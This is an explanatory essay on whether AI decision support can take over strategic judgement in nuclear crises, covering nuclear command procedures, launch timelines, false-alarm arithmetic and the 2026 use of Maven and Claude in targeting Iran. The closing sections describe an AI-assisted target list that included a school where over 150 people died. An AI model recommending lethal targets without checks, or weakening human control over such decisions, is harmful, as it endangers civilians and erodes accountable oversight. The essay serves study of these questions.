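# Human political judgement and AI decision support in strategic and nuclear crisis decisions

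## Who decides in a nuclear crisis, and where can AI come in?

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which governments must consider the possible use of nuclear weapons. Nine states possess these weapons (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), and in each, somebody must be able to decide whether to threaten, escalate (intensify or widen the conflict), wait or concede. Armed forces now prepare many decisions with AI decision support, meaning software that uses AI to sort information, assess threats or propose options for a human decision-maker. Many strategists welcome such software but still hold that the choice in a nuclear crisis is political, because it depends on what a state wants, what it will risk for it and how its leaders read an opponent's intentions, which together make up strategic judgement. They want the choice to be made by people who can answer for it. Testing their view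 requires knowing what a leader decides in such a crisis, how fast, and which parts of the work software could take over.

### Deterrence and the pressure to strike first

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the opponent that it would lose more than it gained. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, which is only as strong as the forces that would survive an attack to carry it out. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability.

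In a simplified example, two states, A and B, each have 100 missiles in silos whose positions the other side knows. Each missile carries several warheads, so 40 missiles are enough to destroy 90 of the opponent's. If A strikes first, B has 10 missiles left to fire at A's cities. If A waits and B strikes first, B has 60 left. If neither attacks, no missiles land on A's cities. If A's leader cares only about how many missiles could hit those cities, then on this crude arithmetic striking first looks better once the leader puts the chance of an attack by B above 10 in 60, or about 17%. B's leader can do the same calculation, and each knows that the other can, which raises both estimates.

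If each side has another 100 missiles on submarines that nobody can find, striking first leaves B with 110 missiles, and waiting leaves B with 160 at worst. The threshold therefore rises to 110 in 160, about 69%. No sane leader would accept 110 missiles either, so the real threshold is higher. The submarines add crisis stability, meaning that neither side feels pressed to strike first during a crisis.

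AI could change both numbers in the calculation. The retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that if AI could reliably locate a state's submarines or mobile missile launchers, that state would be less confident that it could retaliate and would have more reason to strike early. In the example, the 110 would fall back towards 10. AI that processes warning data and intelligence affects the other number, the leader's estimate of how likely an attack is.

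A state can also protect its silo missiles by firing them after sensors report an attack and before the enemy warheads arrive. Strategists call this launch on warning. But it means the government must decide whether to launch nuclear missiles based on a few minutes of sensor data.

### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support the leader's decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems for the United States alone. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement for these systems. Forces must always be able to carry out a president's order,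 under any conditions, and must never launch or detonate a weapon by accident or without that order. These demands are in tension because whatever makes a launch quicker and surer leaves less chance to catch a mistake.

US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) names the same five as current texts. Force management is the assignment, training, deployment and upkeep of nuclear forces. Planning produces and revises the plans for using them. Situation monitoring collects and assesses information about friendly and hostile forces and world events. Decision-making covers review and consultation when a government considers using or moving nuclear weapons. Force direction carries out the decision, which can mean firing weapons, disabling them or stopping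 an operation.

Planning settles a good deal before any crisis begins. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) follows the process from the president's written guidance through the secretary of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the targeting staff at US Strategic Command, with lawyers checking the options along the way. The result is the "black book", a set of ready-made strike options that a military aide carries near the president at all times. Planners simplified it after President Carter complained that it was too dense for a fast decision, and a former aide to President Clinton compared the simplified version to a breakfast menu at a chain restaurant. A president may reject every option and ask for a new one. Planners can put together a small strike fairly quickly, but a large one with entirely new objectives would take longer than a crisis allows. So even without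 AI, the president chooses largely among options that other people prepared earlier.

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI to be used mainly for strategic warning and decision support, and secondarily for "adaptive targeting", the rapid revision of target lists as new intelligence arrives. They also see a use for it in routing messages through damaged or contested networks, which it could do faster than people.

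### From sensor to order

If an adversary fired intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States, they would arrive in less than thirty minutes. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations would pass the data to North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

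The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, divides the process of detecting and assessing a possible attack into four steps. Surveillance detects and reports the event. Correlation combines the sensor data with intelligence. At the warning step, staff check that the information is valid by looking at automated displays and talking to the sensor sites. Assessment estimates how likely it is that an attack is under way, based on the sensors and the judgement of NORAD's commander. The procedure calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, because a fault or unusual natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

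Radars detect missiles later than satellites do. Knight-Boyle puts the first radar detection at about ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles come from, while the president could hear of the alarm within a few minutes. Experts estimate that the president would then have less than ten minutes to decide before the ability to respond was at risk. If the call comes five minutes after launch, radar data would confirm or contradict the satellite warning about halfway through the president's decision time, but the president doesn't have to wait for it.

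During those minutes the command centre connects as many senior officers and officials as it can reach to an emergency conference by secure line. Officers brief the president on the attack and the strike options. If the president wants to consider a nuclear response, the call becomes a formal decision conference. The president confirms his or her identity with a code from a plastic card and states the order. The command centre can turn it into a coded message of about 150 characters and send it in roughly one minute. ICBMs can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews receive the message, and submarines would be ready to fire after about fifteen minutes. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 ICBMs. The votes of two crews are enough to launch, and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

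The pressure to decide quickly comes mostly from silo-based missiles, which an incoming attack could destroy before they are launched. Submarines at sea would still be available an hour later, so a president could wait to see whether the suspected attack arrives before ordering a response.

Many crises would run more slowly than this. Knight-Boyle borrows the political scientist Peter Feaver's distinction between cases where the military wakes up the president and those where the president wakes up the military. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her that a president would most probably raise the question of nuclear use during a crisis or regional war with a nuclear-armed opponent, or in a regional conflict that had grown beyond what anyone expected. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks in such situations. A slow crisis gives analytical software many more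 chances to influence what leaders believe than a sensor alarm does, although debates about AI focus mostly on the alarm.

### Who may give the order

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command of nuclear forces attributes this authority to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The National Security Council first wrote this principle down in 1948. Military advisers may advise the president, and must then transmit and carry out the order. No law requires the president to consult anyone, and no official can veto the order.

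Service members have a duty to refuse an illegal order, which gives them room to question a request for a strike. Kehler said that if a president had called without warning and asked for one, he would have asked what was happening and why they were having the conversation. This safeguard needs time, so it works best when the president starts the discussion and worst when missiles seem to be on their way, which is also when the president depends most on warning system reports.

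Other states organise nuclear command differently, so far as public sources show. Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian system as large, old and, like the American one, under a single decision-maker. India's Nuclear Command Authority has a Political Council under the prime minister and an Executive Council that supports it. Pakistan's National Command Authority is also headed by the prime minister, with the Strategic Plans Division in charge of nuclear matters in practice. Both countries keep their command centres close to the seat of government, which raises the worry that one failure or strike could disable the whole chain of command. China has a simpler system with less Cold War equipment to refit, so it could adopt new technology faster. In a council, more than one person could question a doubtful computer assessment. But the council might not have time to convene, especially in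 a crisis between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, whose missiles would reach each other in far less than half an hour.

### What the word "AI" covers

Computers entered this field in the 1950s, when the American SAGE network linked early warning systems to the centres that controlled fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. This older automation follows rules that engineers write by hand, such as raising a certain alarm if a track has a certain speed and heading. Messmer (2025) explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that a rule-based system gives the same answer to the same input every time, and people can reproduce its decisions. Those decisions can still be wrong. In 1983 a Soviet warning system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to pass the alarm on.

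Machine learning replaces handwritten rules with patterns that a program extracts from examples. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date military decision support systems to the 1970s and describe this shift from elaborate decision trees to training on data. In nuclear warning, a trained classifier could help tell a warhead from a decoy, or combine several weak signals into one firm identification. Saltini and colleagues expect fewer false alarms and faster confirmation, and Messmer agrees that the time gained could help leaders de-escalate. But she objects that a neural network, the usual form of such a classifier, does not show how it reached its answer, and that there is hardly any data from nuclear crises to train it on. The shortage is worse for some tasks than others. Missile tests and space launches provide real examples of rocket plumes, but there is no record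 of how a government behaves in the days before it starts a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed rival.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, summarise, reason and propose actions. A classifier labels a signal, and staff can check that label against a second sensor. An LLM can write a briefing, a draft report or an explanation of what the opponent seems to be doing, which can mislead through what it stresses or leaves out even if every sentence is true. In September 2025 Shanahan considered LLMs too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. The models have improved a great deal since then, but better models do not remove his other concern, that analysts elsewhere in government may use an LLM for an unrelated task and its output may later enter a nuclear assessment without being marked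 as AI-generated.

Wood and colleagues conclude that critics and regulators should name the particular system they mean and avoid the word "AI" wherever they can, because an objection to one system often does not apply to another. This is good advice for nuclear command, but a separate safety check on each system could miss a serious error that passes from one system to the next. Saltini and colleagues stress that warning, decision support and targeting form a continuous cycle in which each stage feeds the next. For example, a classifier's mistake can reappear an hour later in an LLM's summary, stated with confidence.

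### How much a government can hand over

The kind of software is one question and the authority that people give it is another. The same satellite alarm could meet any of these arrangements:

| Degree of delegation | What the software does | What people still do | Typical danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Puts satellite and radar data on one display | Identify the object, assess it and decide | Missing or corrupt data that nobody notices |
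| Assessing | Labels the track an attack and gives a probability | Accept or doubt the label, then decide | A false alarm, or a real attack with a harmless label |
| Recommending | Ranks possible responses | Choose from the list or look beyond it | Aims and options that the ranking leaves out |
| Acting unless stopped | Sends bombers into the air unless an officer cancels within a minute | Use the veto, if there is time | Silence counts as consent, and the opponent sees bombers taking off |
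| Acting alone | Fires missiles when its conditions hold | Nothing, once the system is on | An error that nobody can stop |

Informing and assessing are largely what economists call prediction, which means using data to fill in missing information. Recommending a response takes more than prediction, because software can rank the options only after someone has decided what counts as a good outcome and how much risk is tolerable.

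A less advanced system can have more authority than a more advanced one. Perimeter, the Soviet system nicknamed Dead Hand and usually cited as the example of automated retaliation, dates from the Cold War, long before modern machine learning. A state-of-the-art LLM may only summarize reports. "AI in nuclear command" can describe either, and a person could reasonably oppose one and support the other.

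The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. The term is vague unless the action is specified. In a discussion published as ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire called "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) a profound misreading of American policy. He expects AI throughout warning and detection, but says the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. On that reading, software may do everything from supplying information to recommending a decision. A person may also approve an action without having real control over it. Messmer recalls that American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop. Human control requires that the people responsible be able, in practice, to understand, question,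 delay, change or refuse an action.

Saltini and colleagues disagree with Shanahan about how far AI has already entered NC3, though neither account describes a machine giving the order to use nuclear weapons. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration is under way, citing work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the American nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them, and a 2025 statement in which the head of Strategic Command called AI "central" to modernising NC3. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. The laboratory projects are weak evidence of integration, since research and model testing are far from operational use in a warning centre. The commander's statement is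 harder to reconcile with Shanahan's view, because the commander gave data processing and decision support inside NC3 as AI's purpose.

Both therefore allow a case in which software merges the sensor data, estimates a 95% probability of attack and puts one response at the top of a short list. With six minutes left, the president reads out the code and states the order, and officers turn the keys. The president makes the final decision, but it is unclear how much of the judgement behind it is the president's own.

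## Why is strategic judgement called political?

Strategists who call the choice in a nuclear crisis political often make three claims at once: that machines cannot judge well in war (capability), that only accountable leaders may take such decisions (authority), and that no data can settle what a state should value (goals). A sufficiently good machine would refute the capability claim, but its effect on the other two is harder to say. Many writers on military AI move from one claim to another without saying so.

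### War as an instrument of policy

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz defined war as the use of violence to make an opponent do what we want. He called war a continuation of politics by other means because violence is only a means to a political object, which is whatever the state wants from the opponent. The political object also governs how hard a state fights. A state that wants little will make a small effort and give up fairly easily. But the same object can enrage one people and leave another indifferent, so a commander cannot work out the right amount of force from the object alone.

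Clausewitz expected each government to use the laws of probability to infer its enemy's plans from the enemy's character, situation and actions. The difficulty was that an enemy's power to resist is the product of its means and its will. A government can roughly count the means, but it can only estimate the will from the strength of the enemy's motives. He ridiculed the idea that civilised states might settle wars by comparing their armies without fighting, in "a kind of algebraic action".

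The United States ran into this difficulty in Vietnam. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes how the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968, measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated their counts to please their superiors, and the figures didn't show how determined the Viet Cong were to continue. General Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. In an apocryphal story from the time, Pentagon officials feed everything they can count into a computer, ask when they will win, and learn that they won in 1965. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian army, reasonably fears that AI planning tools will encourage the same trust in numbers, although in Vietnam it arose without AI.

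Clausewitz concluded that political leaders must direct a war. He thought it irrational to ask soldiers for a purely military opinion on what a cabinet should do, because a war plan depends on political aims that soldiers do not set. Nielsen, a US Army major who studied Clausewitz's views on civil-military relations, reads them as supporting extensive political influence over operations, with no clear limit. Clausewitz's argument applies equally well to a purely technical recommendation from software. But it does not show that the person who decides must be accountable. Clausewitz served a king, and the cabinets he knew did not answer to voters.

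Nuclear weapons make another part of Clausewitz's theory harder to apply. He thought real wars fall short of the utmost violence partly because they consist of successive acts, which let governments adjust their efforts as they go. If a single blow decided everything, both sides would prepare to the extreme, since neither could correct an omission afterwards. A large nuclear exchange comes close to that single blow, so governments would have to exercise nearly all their political judgement before the first launch.

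### Why cheaper prediction could make judgement more valuable

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, draw on economics to divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data describe the world, and prediction fills the gaps in them. Judgement is "the specification of payoffs", which means saying how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Action carries out the choice. Their definition of judgement is narrower than strategic judgement, which also includes reading the opponent's intentions.

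Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that easier prediction raises the demand for judgement, because an organisation that makes more predictions needs more people to decide which ones matter and what to do about them. They add that good data become more valuable for the same reason, and that data and clear judgement both tend to be scarce in war.

Goldfarb and Lindsay allow an important exception. If people can specify in advance which action should follow from each prediction, one judgement can cover many cases and a machine can do the rest. Some medical diagnoses, for example, lead straight to a standard treatment, while the treatment of diabetes or depression varies a great deal from patient to patient. Goldfarb and Lindsay think logistics suits automation because the data are plentiful and the aims are clear, while people have the advantage in strategy and command,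 where data are sparse and the aims are hard to settle. They call the combination of clear instructions and sparse data an "automation risk". A rule to retaliate as soon as sensors report a nuclear attack would be an example, because the instruction is simple but nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack.

The comparison with butter implies that judgement becomes more valuable, but not that people will supply it or have time to. An LLM can give a prediction and a recommendation in the same paragraph, which could reduce the demand for human judgement.

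Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, doubts that people can separate prediction from judgement so neatly. The OODA loop is the American military theorist John Boyd's description of decision-making as observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat orienting as prediction, but Johnson points out that for Boyd, orienting included a person's culture, traditions and earlier experience, and shaped what the person noticed as well as what they decided. If Boyd was right, software that takes over orienting also takes over some of the judgement.

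### An invented alarm

The numbers in this example are invented. A government's warning system checks for missile launches at regular intervals. Before any alarm, officials estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance that an attack is under way during a given check. The system raises an alarm 99% of the time when there is an attack and once in 1,000 checks when there is none. During one check, the alarm goes off.

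Over 10 million such checks, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. The remaining 9,999,900 checks would produce about 10,000 false alarms. So only 99 out of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, or about 1%. With *p* for the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is:

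chance of attack after an alarm = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sensor, calm period | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1% |
| Better sensor, calm period | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 9% |
| Original sensor, crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 50% |
| Better sensor, crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 91% |

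Cutting false alarms to a tenth raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to 9%. If officials instead decide that the crisis has made an attack 100 times more likely, the chance is about 50% even with the original sensor. Cutting false alarms to a hundredth would also give about 50%. But engineers can measure a false-alarm rate, since there are plenty of days without an attack, while nobody can measure the 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack.

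More evidence can help a great deal. If a radar with the same error rates also reported an attack during the calm period, the chance of a real attack would rise from 1% to about 91%, as long as the two systems' errors were independent.

An economist would call the 1 in 1,000 estimate a prediction, since an attack either is under way or isn't. But it is an unusual prediction, because past cases are lacking and because, shortly before the alarm, the opponent may not have decided whether to attack or may have been waiting to see what this government would do. This is a good reason to treat reading an opponent's intentions as part of strategic judgement, even though a machine may be able to help with it.

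Officials still have to decide what probability is high enough to act on. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) illustrates this with a weather forecast. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much a person dislikes getting wet and how much they dislike carrying one.

Suppose the government can only launch now or wait. Let L_false be the extra loss from launching when there is no attack, and L_miss the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real. If the chance of an attack is *P*, launching has an expected extra loss of (1 − *P*) × L_false, and waiting has one of *P* × L_miss. Launching has the lower expected loss when *P* × L_miss is greater than (1 − *P*) × L_false, which rearranges to:

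*P* > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

A walker who thinks getting wet is four times as bad as carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a threshold of 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. A walker who finds the two equally annoying has a threshold of 50%. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, only the first walker should take an umbrella, even though both have read the forecast correctly.

The same formula gives the 17% threshold in the earlier example of two states with 100 missiles each, where L_false was 10 missiles and L_miss was 50 (60 minus 10). But state A's leader counted only missiles that might land on A's cities. If the leader thinks that killing people in B for no reason is as bad as 50 more missiles landing on A, L_false becomes 60 and the threshold rises to about 55%, even though the sensors and forces are the same.

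L_miss is equally open to argument. A leader who believes that retaliation would save nobody once the missiles are on their way might set it at zero. The threshold would then be 100%, and that leader would never launch. Another might set it high in the hope of destroying missiles that the enemy has not yet fired. Submarines that could still retaliate later would lower L_miss, which is a reason to wait.

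In a real crisis, a leader can also telephone the opponent or put bombers on alert, and an alert may frighten the opponent and so raise *P*. The formula assumes that somebody can put all these losses on one scale, which many people would refuse to do with millions of deaths.

### Can machines judge well?

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, make a sweeping version of the capability claim. They argue that war requires abduction, that machine learning relies on induction, and that more data or computing power will not solve this problem. Induction draws a general conclusion from many past cases. Abduction looks for the best explanation of a few significant facts, and *Awareness* gives the examples of doctors making a diagnosis and detectives solving a crime. If an opponent's submarines suddenly left port, an analyst using induction would ask how often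 such departures had come before an attack, while an analyst using abduction would ask whether an exercise, a fear of being attacked or preparation for a strike best explained this one. Johnson also counts abduction as a human strength, and adds that a model would have to learn about nuclear crises from simulations.

The journal received Hunter and Bowen's article at the start of November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The article is about "narrow AI", meaning systems for particular tasks, and it treats general AI as science fiction, as does *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, from a year later. Current LLMs are not narrow in this sense. They work through unfamiliar problems in many fields, and in simulated nuclear crises they reason about what an opponent believes and intends. The division between the two kinds of logic is also disputed. The theorist Luciana Parisi,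 discussed in *The Incalculability of the Generated Text*, thinks machine learning already uses abduction as well as induction. And a president would have little reason to care which kind of logic a model used if it explained the submarines' departure correctly as often as the best analysts did.

A more detailed list of obstacles is more convincing today. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* takes eight conditions that favour machine learning from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and finds that war makes all of them harder to meet. Two of the conditions are that the task should not need long chains of reasoning that draw on wide background knowledge, or a detailed explanation of the decision. LLMs have made these two much less important, although the explanation a model gives may not be the real reason for its answer. But the other conditions include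 many past examples with known results, clear feedback and a problem that changes slowly, and a nuclear crisis meets none of these. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that once a machine gets good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will try to change the problem.

People face the same obstacles. No living leader has fought a nuclear war, and enemies deceive people too. Johnson admits that intuition produces biases and blind spots, but thinks that experience, culture, emotion and luck give people "a sporting chance" of judging clearly in the chaos of war. Only comparing people with machines could show whether people have the better chance.

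Human advisers can also fail at much simpler tasks, such as saying clearly how likely a plan is to succeed. Friedman's *War and Chance* describes how President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. They reported that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success", and senior officials cited this judgement for weeks without attaching a number to it. The invasion failed, and Kennedy resented that his military advisers had not expressed their doubts more clearly. In a nuclear alarm, a leader who hears that the system detects 99% of attacks could easily think that an attack is 99% likely. In the invented example the figure is 1%, and software can do this calculation correctly every time.

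The best remaining argument on capability is that nobody can show beforehand that a system will work in a nuclear war. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile defence project. As *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts, Parnas objected that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work. Military software normally becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, and a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. Today's models are far more capable than anything Parnas had seen, but nobody can test them realistically for nuclear war either. *From Reliability to Fit* makes the related point that asking whether a system is reliable works reasonably well for AI that classifies objects, but less well for AI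 that predicts enemy behaviour or recommends actions.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that researchers can measure foresight objectively, even though it is hard to establish that a foreign policy decision was wrong. Researchers could test judgement indirectly by comparing models with experts on thousands of ordinary geopolitical questions. A good record on elections and border clashes would be some evidence of good judgement in a nuclear crisis, but not much, and a president's record has the same limitation. The unqualified claim that machines cannot judge well has therefore become a weak basis for keeping people in charge. Its defenders can still say that nobody can show beforehand that a particular machine would judge well in a nuclear crisis. That justifies caution, but it doesn't show that a person would do better.

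### Who may decide?

Even if a machine judged nuclear crises better than any leader, and everyone knew it, it would not follow that the machine should decide. A patient may refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends, and economists do not get to set taxes just because they understand taxes best. People who must live with a decision want to be able to question whoever made it and, if necessary, remove or punish that person. A court martial can try an officer, but if a court ordered an army to stop using a model, nobody would have answered for the model's decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay worry that spreading judgement through an organisation that relies on AI could similarly mean that "everyone is responsible, and no one is".

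One objection is that accountability is weakest when the stakes are highest. A large nuclear war might leave no elections or courts to hold a leader to account. Some nuclear states have no free elections, and in the United States no official can veto the president's order. But every crisis between nuclear-armed states has ended without nuclear use, and leaders who expect to face their colleagues and the public afterwards have a reason to be careful. This can be true even in a dictatorship, as when Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power two years after the Cuban missile crisis and listed his handling of it among their complaints.

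A more serious problem with insisting on human authority is that a leader could blunder into a nuclear war that a machine would have avoided. Such a war could kill millions of people, many of them in countries where nobody had voted for that leader. Defenders can reply that the leader is free to follow the machine's advice, but this only helps if the leader does so.

Accountable people could also give a machine some authority in advance. A legislature might pass a law allowing software to delay a launch order whenever satellites and radar disagreed. The legislators would be answerable for that law and would have had more than six minutes to consider it. So the authority claim still holds even if a machine has better judgement, but it is weaker than many of its supporters want. It requires accountable people to decide how much power the machine has, but doesn't settle whether they may give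 the machine a great deal of power before a crisis begins.

### Can a model be given a state's goals?

The case for a human decision during the crisis therefore needs a reason why leaders cannot settle everything beforehand, and the goals claim can supply one. Johnson lists questions that he thinks AI handles badly, including which interests a state should sacrifice its soldiers' lives for, when it should seek peace instead of escalating, and what it should do if its allies disagree. Greater skill alone would not answer the question about soldiers' lives, because the answer depends on what a country is prepared to lose and for what. Johnson also asks whether restraint would work better than coercion. That is partly a matter of prediction, which a better machine could help with.

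The think tank CNAS (2017) made a similar distinction when it recommended precise numerical forecasts to governments. It said policymakers would still need a system for assigning values to the possible outcomes. In the alarm example, a leader with a perfect sensor would know whether missiles were coming, but would still have to judge whether there was any value in killing millions of people in return.

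An LLM can generate advice that involves value judgements, whether about taking an umbrella or launching a nuclear strike, because any such advice gives some weight to each possible loss. The weights come from the model's training, its developers' choices and the user's instructions, and they may differ from those the user would have chosen.

A government could try to solve this by having officials write down values for L_false and L_miss, or by having the model infer them from laws, speeches, opinion surveys and past decisions. This is the best reply to the goals claim, and Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines can apply judgements that people have specified in advance. Leaders who set out their priorities calmly beforehand might even express their country's values better than they would when an alarm wakes them at night.

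But the values would still come from people, so the reply supports the goals claim in its strict form. It challenges the idea that leaders must make the judgement during the crisis. Whether they must depends on whether instructions written beforehand would still apply. Clausewitz observed that the same political object can affect a people differently at different times. A government might have told its model that an ally's independence was worth a serious risk of nuclear war. If the ally then begged it to stop fighting, or the opponent occupied one uninhabited island, the instruction would give little guidance. Ministers also often disagree about war aims, and writing down a single set of values would force them to settle disputes that they normally leave open. An opponent who stole those written values would also learn how much it could take without provoking a nuclear response.

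Data have some influence on values. A leader who learned that even a small nuclear war could cause famine on other continents might care much more about avoiding a false launch. But the evidence would change the leader's mind only because the leader already cared about famine.

The goals claim would still hold if a machine foresaw consequences better than people do, because somebody would still have to decide which consequences matter most. Some philosophers believe there are moral truths, and a machine might conceivably be better at finding those too. Citizens would then have to decide whether to accept its findings, which is again a question of authority. For now, a leader who asks a model only whether to launch will get an answer that already includes a judgement about both losses, and may not know what that judgement is.

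## What does AI decision support improve in military use?

Armed forces have used AI decision support far more in conventional war than in nuclear command. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which American officers used to plan strikes on Iran in 2026. Its clearest benefit is speed, although the public evidence for this comes mostly from officials' statements.

### Combining intelligence

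The Pentagon began Project Maven to merge data from drones, radar, satellites and text, and to find targets in it faster than analysts could. Contractors trained computer-vision models on huge amounts of drone footage and other imagery to pick out people and vehicles in live video (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Google left the project in 2018, and the software company Palantir replaced it and built the display that combines the feeds. Maven now merges more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Commanders and their staffs use the merged data for work ranging from choosing targets to directing operations.

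Shabibi describes an early case from the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. While most surveillance was trained on his compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the mistake was in judging what the vehicle was doing there, not in detecting it.

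Outsiders can't tell how often Maven's detections are right, because the military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted. Shabibi studied American operations in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. Maven may not have caused the rise, because the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year. Still, the findings count against the common claim that AI has made targeting more accurate.

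### Logistics and planning

Planning software uses information about forces, weapons, routes and possible targets to produce a draft that staff officers can correct. Defense One (2026) reports that Maven shortens stages of an air campaign, including two late ones in which one directorate turns the target database into a war plan and another uses the plan to write orders for individual units. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign against Iran, said AI helped his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Officials who worked on a Pentagon inquiry gave the Los Angeles Times a more modest estimate. They said staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, and Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

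Neither claim comes with a defined task, a comparison group or a count of errors. A fall from hours to minutes is large enough to believe without careful measurement, but it does not show whether the lists were good.

Drafting a target list faster also does not reduce the time needed to check it. If an analyst needs half an hour to check one target properly, a list of 1,000 targets takes 500 hours to check. If software cuts the drafting from eight hours to five minutes, the total work falls from 508 hours to just over 500. It falls much further only if analysts spend less time checking.

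Logistics is better suited to automation, as Goldfarb and Lindsay expected, because staff can easily check whether a convoy arrived on time, and can find and fix a bad forecast within days. But measured savings of time, fuel or money from the Pentagon's current systems do not appear to be public.

### Proposing targets in Iran

The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said they relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven by then included Anthropic's LLM, Claude. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

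It is unclear what Claude contributed to any particular target. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, and Cooper said that people made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

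### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, the general in charge submitted a first version in April and Centcom has held it since. The fullest account comes from interviews with unnamed officials involved in the inquiry, which the Los Angeles Times published in September.

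They describe several smaller failures. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American intelligence still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school had walls and separate entrances dividing it from the base, and that by 2018 it had painted walls and a football pitch. One analyst noticed changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with the old label, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

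The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalize the target list. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they did. Nobody from the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut Centcom's team from ten people to one, and planners had decided not to involve the group. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have caught the mistake.

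Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. An anonymous source familiar with the matter said the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and that it has already caught some anomalies. This account is weak evidence of a benefit because it comes from one source and includes no figures. But AI could plausibly do well at comparing old labels with new images, which would have been useful in Minab.

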